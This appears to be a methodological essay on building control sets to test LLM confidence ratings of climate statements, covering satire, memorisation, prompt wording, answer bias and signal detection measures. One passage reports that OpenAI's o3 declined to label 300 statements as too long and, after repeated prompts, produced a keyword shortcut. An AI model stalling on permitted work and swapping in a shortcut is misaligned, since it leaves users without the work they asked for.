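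Wojtczak, McQuire and colleagues, in *Performance of Large Language Models in the Cognitive Analysis of Misinformation* (2026), compared how well four OpenAI models and human annotators identified misinformation in social media posts. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, was 67.2% accurate, while the annotators were 70.1% accurate. The researchers also report that the models struggled to detect sarcasm and work out what users intended.

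The two accuracy figures are less impressive than they look because misinformation made up 88% of the posts, so labelling every post misinformation would have scored about 88%. The sarcasm finding is more relevant to a control set, although it concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which is now an old model.

None of these studies collects confidence labels, and a model that can detect satire might still label a satirical sentence "high". Detection scores are therefore only indirect evidence of how a model would do on the control.

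#### When a search engine repeated a joke

In May 2024, Google showed some users AI-written search summaries with advice to eat at least one small rock a day. The advice came from an Onion article that a geology software company had reposted on its website. Google announced later that month that it had limited the use of satire and humour in the summaries, and it has since replaced the underlying models several times, so the incident is weak evidence about today's systems.

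Google changed which pages the summaries could draw on. Such a change can stop a system from repeating a joke even if its model cannot tell that eating rocks is bad advice. A control sentence comes with no web page attached, so it tests the model's own judgement. An evaluator should turn off web search during the test, because otherwise the model may find the article on The Onion's website.

### Recognising the source instead of judging the content

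A model may also have memorized The Onion's articles in training, since they have been on the public web for decades and collections like the two above make them easy to download. If the model associates a headline with The Onion, it can answer "low" without assessing whether the event happened.

A model that remembers a joke came from The Onion may rate it "low" for that reason, as a person who recognised the source would. This is a sensible way to treat a joke, but it makes the joke a poor control, because remembering a source doesn't show how the model judges a climate statement. It also gives the wrong rating for The Onion's real news items, where the source suggests "low" but the facts support "high".

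An evaluator can check whether a model has memorised articles with a method that Kent Chang and others used in 2023 and that Lacombe and colleagues describe. Chang's team hid a name in a sentence from a book and asked a model to supply it. They chose sentences in which people could not guess the name from the context, so a correct answer indicated that the model had seen the book.

The Onion's articles suit this method because they are full of invented local people. In "World's Oldest American Dies At 72", the dead man is called Gus Rolnicki. If a model supplies that name when it is hidden, it has almost certainly memorised the article. A wrong answer is less informative, because the model may have memorised the headline but not the name.

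As with FEVER, an evaluator can also compare old Onion headlines with newly written ones about events the model's training data should cover. If the model gives "low" to the old headlines and "high" to the new ones, it was probably relying on memorized headlines.

### Satirical headlines with serious twins

West and Horvitz collected their pairs through the same online game, *Unfun.me*. A player received an Onion headline and had to make it look serious by changing as few words as possible. Other players then rated how likely it was that the result came from a serious outlet. The score for the player who made the change was:

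R = √(r × s), where s = 1 − d / L

Here r is the average rating from 0 to 1, and s is the similarity between the two headlines. The similarity is 1 − d/L, where d is the number of words the player inserted, deleted or replaced, and L is the number of words in the longer headline. Changing "God" to "Bob Dylan" counts as two edits in a headline of six words, so s is about 0.67. With an average rating of 0.9, the score would be about 0.77. The score would be zero if nobody believed the headline or if it kept none of the original words.

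Players produced 2,801 altered versions of 1,191 headlines, and a third of the versions differed from the original by a single word. Of the 1,806 versions with at least two ratings, 654 convinced most of their raters. Each of these versions forms a matched pair with its original, like "The girl was nursed" and "The crayon was nursed".

But the serious version isn't always true. "Hollywood mourns passing of Robin Williams" is true (the original had "16th or 17th Lassie" in place of the actor). "City opens new art museum", originally "art jail", is impossible to check without knowing the city. A player made up the Bob Dylan headline. A model that gives "high" to all three is rating how much they sound like news.

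The evaluator therefore needs to label the serious versions for truth as well, and can then build a set that varies tone and truth separately:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds satirical | Sailor Survives 24 Days At Sea Eating Only Ketchup, Seasonings | Expectant Couple Hoping For Human Baby, But Get A Neanderthal |
| Sounds serious | Tim Cook Takes 40% Pay Cut | Tim Cook Takes 40% Pay Rise |

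The two true headlines are real news items from the Onion collection. The Neanderthal example combines an Onion headline with the end of its article, and the pay rise example is the real headline, deliberately altered. A model that labels by content should give higher labels to the true column than to the false one. If a model gives higher labels to the serious row regardless of truth, its labels depend on tone.

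Real headlines that sound satirical are easy to find. Poynter's *Blog highlights real headlines that read like they're in The Onion* includes "Alton attorney accidentally sues himself". The Reddit forum r/NotTheOnion collects similar stories, and thedevastator has published a dataset of its posts with links for checking each story. Local stories make weaker test items than national news because they may be missing from a model's training data.

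People should also read the headlines before the test, since an edit can leave a sentence that is neither funny nor sensible. In *Getting Serious about Humor* (2024), raters decide whether a headline sounds real, satirical or neither, and if they choose "neither", they record whether it is ungrammatical or incoherent. An evaluator can use the same questions to confirm that each headline has the intended tone, and then check its truth separately.

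## Asking the question and scoring the answers

The evaluator gives each control sentence to the model and scores the reply. The same model can look cautious or over-confident depending on how the prompt describes the sentence and how the evaluator counts replies that contain no label.

### One sentence from prompt to score

In the method of Lacombe and colleagues, the evaluator inserts a sentence, for example the false "Lisbon is the capital of Norway," into a fixed template. The template first calls the model a knowledgeable assistant. It then states that humans have rated the statement as low, medium, high or very high confidence, based on the evidence and on agreement among their peers, and asks which level they chose. The template then lists the permitted replies, gives the sentence and ends with the word "Confidence:", after which the model writes its answer.

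A program converts the reply into a score. The expected reply here, "low", scores 0. A reply such as "That's false" is correct but contains no label, so it counts as no answer. The program also has to handle longer replies, where a simple search for "high" would match "very high" and a search for "low" would match "below".

Most models keep to a short format when the prompt asks for one. Braun requested one-word answers, and of 38,010 replies to his questions with two named options, 92.4% contained only the chosen option. Another 7.5% began with the option and continued with an explanation. Free answers are much harder to score. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, used a program to match three small models' answers to trivia questions against lists of correct ones. He checked 1,200 of its decisions by hand and found a missed-match rate of 30.1%, mostly because the lists were incomplete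 or the replies were long-winded. Evaluators who use fixed labels should still read the replies that their scoring program couldn't score.

### What the two prompts leave unequal

Lacombe and colleagues used one template for the climate statements and another for the control sentences.

| Part of the prompt | Climate statements | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|
| The model's role | A knowledgeable climate science assistant | A knowledgeable assistant |
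| Source of the statement | The IPCC's sixth assessment | None given |
| Who rated it | Climate scientists | Humans |
| Basis of the rating | Evidence and agreement among peers | The same |
| Permitted replies | Four labels or "I don't know" | The same |

The researchers had good reason to remove the IPCC from the control prompt, since it did not write the control sentences, such as the one placing Lisbon in Norway. But the change also removed a sign of authority. If a model gives higher labels to any statement attributed to climate scientists, this will affect its labels in the climate test but not in the control. The model can therefore pass the control even if its climate labels depend partly on the named source.

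The word "humans" in the control prompt is also vague. Agreement among climate scientists is informative, but "humans" could mean experts, fact-checkers or members of the public. This hardly matters for "Lisbon is the capital of Norway", but for an obscure true claim, a model might reasonably answer "medium" because it predicts that ordinary people would be unsure.

A third run, with the climate statements in the control prompt, would measure the effect of the prompt directly. The control prompt would still be accurate, because climate scientists are humans. If the average label is lower without the mention of the IPCC, the difference is how much the mention had added. Lacombe and colleagues don't report such a run. The opposite test, with general facts in the climate prompt, would require a false statement about where the facts came from.

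### Permission to say "I don't know"

Both prompts contain conflicting instructions. One sentence allows the model to answer "I don't know", but the format line below it limits the answer to "low", "medium", "high" or "very high". A model that follows the format line strictly cannot give that answer, even if it recognises that a sentence is nonsense.

This makes the no-answer rates harder to compare between models. Command-XL labelled all 100 meaningless sentences, which may be partly because it was following the format line. GPT-4 declined less often than the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, perhaps for the same reason. Lacombe and colleagues also caution that calling the model "knowledgeable" may make it less likely to answer "I don't know". The simplest fix is to include "I don't know" in the format line of both prompts.

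Giving a model a way to decline can also change the answers it does give. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, tested four models on questions from seven collections. They first classified each model's knowledge of each answer as correct, wrong or missing. They then asked each question in two forms, one requiring "yes" or "no" and one offering a choice between two full statements. The models leaned further towards the negative answer in the yes-or-no form, and the difference was largest where knowledge was missing. Adding an "I don't know" option generally reduced this bias, while asking for step-by-step reasoning tended to increase it.

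The finding matters for a control set made of easy facts, because such a set can miss a model's habit of giving the same answer whenever it doesn't know. A model with this habit may judge sentences about rivers and capitals correctly, but it will fall back on its habitual answer more often with climate findings, where it is less likely to know. The unverifiable sentences are more likely to reveal the habit, provided that the model labels them instead of declining.

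### How far the wording moves the answers

Lacombe and colleagues (2025) varied the wording of the climate prompt and found the results "largely unchanged", but they give no figures. Their other results call for some caution, because changing how Gemini 2.5 Pro received the climate statements raised its labels with little effect on its accuracy. When it received the statements one at a time, it scored 48.7% and its labels were 0.066 of a level too high on average. When it received all 300 in a single prompt, it scored 45.3% and its labels were 0.353 of a level too high.

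GPT-3.5-turbo's average on the 300 climate statements also differs between the two studies, from 0.046 too low in 2023, without examples, to 0.226 too high in 2025. OpenAI may have updated the model in the meantime, and the researchers may have changed the prompt or settings, so the cause is unclear. Either way, an evaluator should not compare a new climate result with an old control result, even if the model's name is the same.

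In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) tested how attributing a claim to a source affects a model's replies. They took 110,282 true and false claims from four fields, including 22,924 from FEVER, and presented them with no citation, a real citation or an invented one. A second model compared each reply with the correct answer to decide whether the reply was an error. The table gives the error rates for four of the seven models.

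| Model | True claims, no citation | True claims, invented citation | False claims, no citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% | 17.0% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% | 21.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% | 19.4% |

An invented citation made all seven models worse on true claims, by 3 to 22 percentage points. On false claims, invented citations reduced errors for Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT 5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and increased them for three other models. Results also differed by 4 to 17 points depending on the citation's position and form, and an opening such as "According to..." was often the worst. The journal's prestige made almost no difference.

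On the FEVER claims, the error rate for true statements with an invented citation reached 77.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. That figure may overstate how often the model denied a fact, because the marking model could not check whether a source existed and may have counted some replies that questioned only the citation as errors. The IPCC is also a real and relevant source, unlike the invented papers. Even so, the results show that naming a source can make a model more likely to reject a statement as well as to accept it, so mentioning the IPCC does not necessarily raise the climate labels.

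The form of the request also affects how often models challenge false statements. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) compares a direct question ("Is the following statement true?") with requests for help in which a student or professor mentions the same statement in passing. It tests seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 537 false and 179 true statements, each in five languages. Models generally challenged false statements less often when the user only asked for reading suggestions. They challenged the statements in 65.3% of their replies to such requests, and 29.4% of the replies mixed criticism with approval. They also challenged a statement less often when the user attributed it to a textbook than to a friend.

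The confidence prompt falls between these two forms because it draws attention to the statement but concerns what other people thought of it rather than whether it is true. An evaluator can therefore ask directly, in a separate run, whether the statement is true. If a model answers "false" to the direct question about the Lisbon sentence but "high" to the confidence prompt, the error lies in how it handled the confidence question rather than in its factual knowledge.

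### Leaning towards "yes" or "no"

Rewording a question can also reveal a preference for one of the permitted answers. Braun's study, which found no human-like agreement bias, shows how hard it is to tell what such a preference is for. His English tasks gave GPT-4o 3,394 questions in each form.

| Form of the question | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two named options | 2,129 | 1,265 |
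| Is the first option right? | 1,249 ("yes") | 2,145 ("no") |
| Do you disagree with the first option? | 1,476 ("no") | 1,918 ("yes") |

Braun's counts fit a preference for rejecting the proposed answer, whichever word expresses the rejection, although he concludes that models favour the word "no". For the disagreement question, he compares GPT-4o's 1,476 "no" answers with the 1,265 times it had chosen the second option, and finds an increase. But "no" to that question means accepting the first option, which GPT-4o had chosen 2,129 times, so "no" became less common on that comparison. All five of his models show the same pattern in English.

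In a confidence task, a model with that preference would give "low" to almost anything, and only the true sentences would expose it.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, developed a way to separate the possible causes. He gave ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a set of moral dilemmas, more than 1.35 million times in all. He asked whether they approved of an action and, separately, whether they opposed it, and he printed either "yes" or "no" first. His measure runs from −1, where the model always answers "no", through 0, where its answers to the two questions are consistent, to +1, where it always answers "yes". If Y is the result with "yes" printed first and N the result with "no" printed first, then:

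effect of the word = (Y + N) / 2

effect of the position = (Y − N) / 2

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, Y was −0.91. Huang attributes −0.70 of this to the word "no" and −0.21 to a preference for the option printed last, which implies that N was −0.49. He could not have separated the two effects if he had used only one printed order.

He then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral letters to see whether a model preferred the affirmative verdict itself. With its reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6 Luna appeared almost unbiased on the ordinary yes-or-no check (−0.08), but with the letters it favored the affirmative verdict by 0.42, the largest such preference of any model tested. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting had at least one measurable bias. Moral dilemmas have no agreed answer, so these biases can influence the responses more than they can for a question about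 Lisbon.

The direction of the preference is hard to predict. On plain questions, *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) reports an average of −0.11, a mild preference for "no". Rephrasing the questions with a negation reversed the preference in 19 of 48 combinations of model and language. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports strong preferences for "yes" in some models and for "no" in others.

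Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, give a reason to doubt that an evaluator could measure a model's bias on the control set and subtract it from the climate results. They tested 12 open-weight models (models anyone can download) on about 6,600 yes-or-no questions, half with the answer "yes", and every model leaned towards "no". They corrected the bias by estimating it from a sample of the same questions, which raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on a reading test from 59.0% to 87.9%.

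The corrections seldom transferred to other prompts or question sets. Bhatt and Ivanova called a transfer successful if it kept at least 80% of the improvement in both accuracy and bias. Only 10.4% of transfers to a different prompt and 21.9% of transfers to a different set of questions met that standard. The climate test and its control use different prompts and different questions, so the control can show that a model tends to answer "high", but it gives only a rough idea of how much that tendency affected the climate labels.

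The evaluator can adapt Huang's method to four labels by listing them from "very high" to "low" in half of the runs, for both the climate statements and the control sentences. If the model's labels depend on the content of the sentences, they should be nearly the same in either order.

### When a model gives no label

Lacombe and colleagues leave no-answer responses out of their averages. This makes little difference for the climate statements. GPT-3.5-turbo labelled 295 of the 300, with an average of 1.46. The average would have been 1.44 if it had labelled the other five "low" and 1.49 if it had labelled them "very high".

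GPT-3.5-turbo gave no label to 57 of the 100 meaningless sentences, so its average covers only the other 43. If those 43 labels averaged 1.0, the average for all 100 sentences could be anything from 0.43 to 2.14, depending on how the model would have labelled the missing 57.

Leaving out unlabelled sentences can also make equally good behaviour look different. A second model might give the same 43 labels and answer "low" to the other 57 sentences. Its average would be 0.43 instead of 1.0, so it would appear much less confident about nonsense. Yet both models responded acceptably to those 57 sentences, since the scheme allows either "low" or no label.

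With true and false sentences, omissions can make a model look better than it is. If it labels 20 famous facts "very high" and 20 obvious falsehoods "low" but declines to label the other 160 sentences, its true-false gap is 3.0, the largest possible. That gap is correct for the 40 sentences it labelled, but readers would assume it covers all 200.

Evaluators should report the no-answer rate beside every average, separately for each type of sentence. Publishing a count of each label is better still, because readers can then calculate any average they want. Evaluators should also separate "I don't know" from replies that the program could not interpret and from refusals based on company policy. Huang did something similar for free-text answers, with one category for replies that made no clear commitment and another for policy refusals. Khurana and colleagues excluded refusals from their error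 rates, which was reasonable because every model refused less than 2% of the time.

### Telling discrimination from bias

A model's labels depend on its discrimination, which is how well it separates true sentences from false ones, and its bias, which is how readily it answers "high" to any sentence. The true-false gap mainly measures discrimination, because raising every label by one level doesn't change the gap unless some labels are already at the top of the scale.

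Signal detection theory is a way to measure the two separately. Psychologists developed it for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, where one listener may report more tones than another because they hear better or because they are more willing to say "yes". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes the theory as one in which an observer reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. In a control set, the signal is truth, and the model answers "high" when a sentence seems well enough supported.

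Let H be the share of true sentences that the model labels "high" or "very high", and F the share of false sentences that it labels in the same way. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution. It converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the model's evidence for true sentences and its evidence for false ones. If d′ is 0, the model cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, shows where the threshold lies. The model answers "high" readily when c is negative and reluctantly when c is positive.

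Here are two invented models:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| H, true sentences labelled high | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| F, false sentences labelled high | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| z(H) | 1.28 | 0.52 |
| z(F) | 0.84 | −0.84 |
| d′ | 0.44 | 1.37 |
| c | −1.06 | 0.16 |

Model C accepts more of the true sentences than Model D, so it would score higher on a test with no false ones. But it also accepts most of the false sentences, and its negative c reflects this bias toward accepting sentences as true. Model D separates true sentences from false ones far better.

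Subtracting F from H also measures discrimination, but it treats all 10-point differences alike. In signal detection theory, a difference near either end of the scale requires stronger evidence than the same difference in the middle. A model with H at 0.95 and F at 0.85 has a d′ of 0.61, while one with H at 0.55 and F at 0.45 has a d′ of 0.25.

#### Four labels instead of two

The formulas need a division into "high" and "not high", and the evaluator has to decide where to draw it. Suppose that Model D labels 100 true sentences "low" 11 times, "medium" 19 times, "high" 31 times and "very high" 39 times. For 100 false sentences, the counts are 55, 25, 15 and 5. Its true-false gap is 1.98 − 0.70, or 1.28. The same labels give these results at three cut-offs:

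| Labels that count as "high" | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Medium" and above | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.35 | −0.55 |
| "High" and above | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| "Very high" only | 0.39 | 0.05 | 1.37 | 0.96 |

Discrimination is almost the same at every cut-off, but c depends heavily on which one is used, so the evaluator should choose the cut-off before the test and publish it.

The formulas assume that the evidence varies equally for true and false sentences, which may not hold for real models. Cacioli found unequal variation in all 42 of his test conditions, although he studied models' own right and wrong answers instead of supplied statements. If d′ changes markedly between cut-offs, the area under the curve (AUC) is a safer measure. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true sentence gets a higher label than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Model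 D's AUC is 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Another difficulty is that z is infinite when H or F is 0 or 1. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses the usual remedy, a log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of "high" labels and 1 to the number of sentences. With this correction, a model that answers "high" to all 100 true and all 100 false sentences has a d′ of 0 and a c of about −2.58. A perfect model has a d′ of about 5.16 with 100 sentences of each type but only 4.67 with 50, so perfect scores on control sets of different sizes are not comparable.

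The 2023 climate study gives averages but not H and F, so nobody can calculate d′ for its models from the published figures.

#### Discrimination hidden behind a bias

A model with a strong bias toward one answer may still be able to tell the items apart. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports a pilot in which four commercial models judged whether people or AI systems had written short German chat messages. Each model identified at most 16% of the AI messages under every version of the prompt. But when Laubrock ranked the messages by the models' confidence ratings, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90, so it could often tell the messages apart even though it almost always answered "human". GPT-5.4-mini's AUC was 0.20 to 0.34, which is below chance, so its ratings ran in the wrong direction. Bias alone cannot produce that result, because it moves all the answers the same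 way.

Models can also discriminate while using only a small part of a scale. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate their confidence in their own trivia answers on a ten-step scale. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct put more than 80% of its answers in the two highest steps and still had an AUC of 0.769. The researchers also found that the AUC was misleadingly high on some multiple-choice tests, because models lowered their confidence when their own answer was missing from the options. A good d′ or AUC shows that the ratings separate the two groups of sentences, but a surface cue can produce that separation.

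Changing the prompt often affects bias more than discrimination. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* reports this for refusals of unsafe requests. d′ is therefore the better choice for comparing results from different prompts, but the set-up can still affect it. Cacioli varied temperature, which controls how much a model's replies vary, and expected only c to change. Discrimination also changed, with AUC rising by 0.071 to 0.146 between the lowest and highest settings.

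#### Questionnaires with invented items

Psychologists have used the same reasoning to catch people who claim to know more than they do. In 2003, Delroy Paulhus and colleagues described an over-claiming questionnaire, which asks people how familiar they are with a list of names, events and terms, some of which are invented. A knowledgeable person recognises many real items and few invented ones, while a person who over-claims reports knowing both. Signal detection formulas give one score for knowledge and another for the tendency to claim familiarity.

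*Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) gives "choraline" as an example of an invented item, a word that some people claim to know because it resembles "chlorine". The researchers tried the questionnaire on one of OpenAI's GPT models and dropped it after two perfect scores. *PhantomBench* (2026) has two kinds of question about invented concepts. Some ask whether a concept exists, and others assume that it does, for example by asking where it happened. Evaluators could use the same contrast with meaningless control sentences, since the confidence prompt assumes that somebody has rated them.

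### How much 100 sentences can show

A no-answer rate from 100 sentences is an estimate of how the model would treat the larger collection they came from. The Wilson interval gives a range for the underlying rate. If p is the observed share, n the number of sentences and k is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are:

[p + k²/2n ± k√(p(1 − p)/n + k²/4n²)] / (1 + k²/n)

| Result | Observed | 95% Wilson interval |
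|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo gives no label to a meaningless sentence | 57 of 100 | 47.2% to 66.3% |
| GPT-4 gives no label to a meaningless sentence | 25 of 100 | 17.5% to 34.3% |
| Command-XL gives no label to a meaningless sentence | 0 of 100 | 0% to 3.7% |
| Any rate near one-half on the satirical sentences | About half of 37 | About 35% to 65% |

The more familiar formula, p ± k√(p(1 − p)/n), works well for rates near 50% but fails near 0% and 100%. Command-XL declined none of the 100 sentences, so the formula gives a range of 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never declines. Control results are often close to 0% or 100%, so the Wilson interval is the better default.

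To compare two models on the same sentences, the evaluator should use a paired test, such as the McNemar test that Braun applied to his question forms. The McNemar test uses only the sentences on which the two models' results differ, which removes the variation from sentences that are easy or hard for both.

The estimates of d′ are uncertain too. With 100 true and 100 false sentences, an approximate 95% interval for Model D runs from 0.99 to 1.75, well above zero. For Model C it runs from 0.00 to 0.88, so the model may be unable to separate true from false. A control set of this size is too small to reliably distinguish weak discrimination from none, though it can identify a model that discriminates well.

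Repeating the same questions does not solve this. Ten runs of 100 sentences produce 1,000 replies, but they still concern only 100 sentences, and an unusual choice of sentences affects every run. Huang calculated his intervals from at most 18 dilemmas per comparison, despite the 1.35 million replies. The evaluator has to add new sentences to narrow the range.

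## Which explanations a passed check rules out

A model passes the control set if its labels match the expected responses. A pass is evidence against an explanation of the model's climate labels only if the model would have failed were that explanation true.

### Five imaginary models

The table shows the results we should expect on the four types of sentence from five hypothetical models that produce their labels in different ways.

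| Imaginary model | True | False | Meaningless | Satirical | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant labeller: answers "high" every time | "High" | "High" | "High" | "High" | Fails |
| Random labeller: picks any of the four labels | Average of 1.5 | Average of 1.5 | Average of 1.5 | Average of 1.5 | Fails |
| Plausibility judge: rates how natural a sentence sounds | Mostly high | Mostly low | Low if odd, high if ordinary | Mostly low | Can pass |
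| Generalist: knows everyday facts but no climate science | High | Low | Low or no label | Low or no label | Passes |
| Climate specialist: knows everyday facts and the climate evidence | High | Low | Low or no label | Low or no label | Passes |

The constant labeller has a true-false gap of zero whichever label it uses. The random labeller's gap also averages zero. With 100 true and 100 false sentences, it would fall within about 0.3 of zero in 95% of tests. GPT-4's gap of 1.6 is far outside that range.

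The plausibility judge does better than one might expect because "Lisbon" appears near "Portugal" in ordinary text far more often than near "capital of Norway", so the false sentence sounds wrong. For famous facts like this one, knowing which words belong together is nearly the same as knowing the fact. The judge would do worse on "Rogue appears in Canadian comic books", which is false according to FEVER but sounds fine, and it would give "Mia ate a cake" a high label. It passes only if most of the false sentences sound wrong and most of the meaningless ones are strange.

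The generalist and the specialist differ only in what they know about the climate, and the control set contains no climate statements. Suppose an evaluator starts by treating all five models as equally likely, at 20% each. She estimates that the constant and random labellers cannot pass, that the plausibility judge has a 60% chance of passing, and that the other two have a 90% chance. After a pass, Bayes' rule gives the specialist a probability of:

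(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.375

The specialist and the generalist are now each 37.5% likely, almost twice as likely as before. They stay equally likely however many general facts the evaluator adds.

### GPT-4 on general claims and on climate statements

In their 2023 climate study, Lacombe and colleagues report that GPT-4, without examples, gave an average score of 1.80 to statements that experts had labelled "very high", 1.76 to "high", 1.45 to "medium" and 1.16 to "low". The gap between the top and bottom groups is 0.64, compared with 3 for a perfect model.

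| | True minus false general claims | "Very high" minus "low" climate statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.1 | 0.59 |
| Command-XL | Not stated | 0.22 |
| Three human volunteers | Not tested | 0.42 |
| Perfect answers | 2 to 3 | 3 |

GPT-4's climate gap has a margin of error of about 0.24, judging by the spread of its labels, so the labels depended on something in the statements. But they barely distinguished "very high" from "high".

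The climate task is harder, so a smaller gap is expected there. However, the gap on one task poorly predicts the gap on the other. GPT-4's gap on general claims was 0.5 larger than GPT-3.5-turbo's, but its climate gap was only 0.05 larger. With four examples in the prompt, the climate gaps rose to 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.65 for GPT-3.5-turbo, so GPT-4 may have had an ability that the plain prompt did not bring out.

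The volunteers were not scientists, so they are the closest example of a real generalist. They would surely have passed a test on capitals and rivers, and their climate gap was about two-thirds the size of GPT-4's. The group was small, but the result shows that someone who knows little climate science can pass the control and still get a positive climate gap.

### Judging by the wording

The 2025 study accidentally tested how well wording alone can predict the labels. Lacombe and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 all 300 climate statements in one file. It did not label them directly, replying that the task would be too long. After repeated prompts, it wrote a short program that chose labels by keyword, such as "high" for "very likely", "medium" for "suggest" and "low" for "unlikely".

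The program, which uses a list of keywords, matched the experts on 40.7% of the statements. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the prompted models without web search, matched them on 48.7%, and always answering "high" would have matched them on 33.3%. The program's lead over a constant answer was therefore about half of Gemini's.

The keywords measure likelihood, which the IPCC rates separately from confidence. On its likelihood scale, "very likely" means a probability of 90–100%. The physical science report gives a "very likely" range of 2°C to 5°C for how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. It has high confidence in the lower limit but medium confidence in the upper one, so the keyword rule would be right about only one end of the range.

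Passing the control set rules out a model that labels every sentence by its hedging words. FEVER claims contain almost no hedges, so such a model would give nearly all of them the same default label. A model that recalls simple facts when it can, and relies on hedges when it can't, would still pass.

Similar scores do not prove that Gemini used the hedges, because the two methods may have been right about different statements. An evaluator could test whether it did by splitting the 300 statements into those that contain one of the program's keywords and those that don't. If a model's accuracy on the statements without keywords falls to about what it would get by always giving the same answer, the model probably depends on the keywords.

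### Remembering the reports

A model might also have been trained on the IPCC reports and have memorized the labels printed in them. GPT-3.5-turbo's training data ended in September 2021, after the physical science report came out but before the reports on impacts and mitigation. The slope of the models' scores against the experts' labels was generally about twice as high for the physical science report as for the later two.

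| Model | Physical science, zero-shot | Later reports, zero-shot | Physical science, few-shot | Later reports, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.368 | 0.184 | 0.435 | 0.189 |
| GPT-4 | 0.399 | 0.200 | 0.445 | 0.297 |
| Command-XL | 0.139 | 0.060 | 0.301 | 0.239 |

Lacombe and colleagues say that this difference "strongly suggests" recall, but they also warn that the reports cover different topics. The models may have been trained on more text about physical climate science than about, say, energy policy. The sample is also small, with 95 test statements from the physical science report, 10 of them labelled "very high". If that report uses likelihood terms more often than the others, a model that relies on hedging words would also do better on it.

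Two further facts suggest that recall was patchy at best. The IPCC published the physical science report in August 2021, about a month before GPT-3.5-turbo's training data ended, so the data probably held few copies of it. Some of the models in the 2025 study had training data that ended after all three reports, yet none of the prompted models scored above 48.7% without search. A model that had memorized most of the printed labels should have come much closer to the 89.3% that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached with search.

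Testing newer models can separate the effect of recall from that of topic. If recall caused the difference between the reports, the difference should shrink in a model that saw all three in training, but if the topics caused it, it should remain. The control set cannot separate the two effects, because answering questions about the Danube also depends on memory.

### What a failed check shows

The researchers offered the control set as one check among several, and it exposed Command-XL's general tendency to give high labels. But a model can also fail by misreading "confidence". If it takes the word to mean how settled a question is, it would give "very high" to "Lisbon is the capital of Norway" and "low" to "Mia ate a cake", because nobody knows whether she did. A model that tends to answer "high" would give high labels to both. Command-XL gave high labels to the ReCOGS sentences, most of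 which nobody could check, and this fits the general tendency better than the misreading.

Failing the control also doesn't prove that a model lacks skill in the subject. RoBERTa-Large, the small model trained on CLIMATEX statements, beat every prompted model without search on the climate test. But it was trained only to give climate sentences one of four labels. It would probably fail the control, because it can't decline to label a sentence and there is little reason to expect it to label sentences about Lisbon sensibly.

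For a prompted model, the evaluator should first check whether the prompt caused the failure. She can ask a more direct question. If the developer lets users see the model's word probabilities, she can also skip the question and compare the probabilities of "Black Sea" and "Baltic Sea" after "The Danube flows into the". A model that strongly favours "Black Sea" but rates both complete sentences "high" has probably learned the fact and mishandled the confidence question.

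### Comparing what models answer with what they predict

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used this comparison to study introspection, meaning a model's ability to report on its own internal state. They tested 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. For each item, they measured a model's preference between two options directly, from its probabilities:

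direct preference = log P(option 1) − log P(option 2)

After using a direct measure, the researchers asked the model which option was better and averaged the result over both orders of the options. In the first experiment, the options were a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. Both methods were accurate, so the researchers could argue that the models had not simply misunderstood the prompts. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better on the direct measure, while larger ones did better when asked. A small model's failure on a control set may therefore be due more to the question than to a lack of knowledge.

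Both methods were accurate, but they often disagreed about individual items, with a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.25. A model's good score when asked one way does not establish how it would behave when asked another way.

The second experiment asked which of two words better continued a text. It used 1,000 items of each of four kinds:

| Text | Is there a correct answer? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Yes | Nearly perfect |
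| News from after most models' training data ended | Yes | Nearly perfect |
| Grammatical nonsense | No | Random choices |
| Random words | No | Random choices |

The researchers included nonsense for a different reason than the climate study did. On Wikipedia text, a model's answers and its probabilities both tend to favour the correct word, so they agree whether or not the model can introspect. One model's answers agree with another model's probabilities for the same reason. Nonsense has no correct word, which removes this source of agreement and makes any introspection easier to detect.

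If a model could consult its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model, such as one trained the same way from a different random starting point. Song and colleagues found no such advantage on any of the four kinds of text. They acknowledge that other settings or larger commercial models might give a different result.

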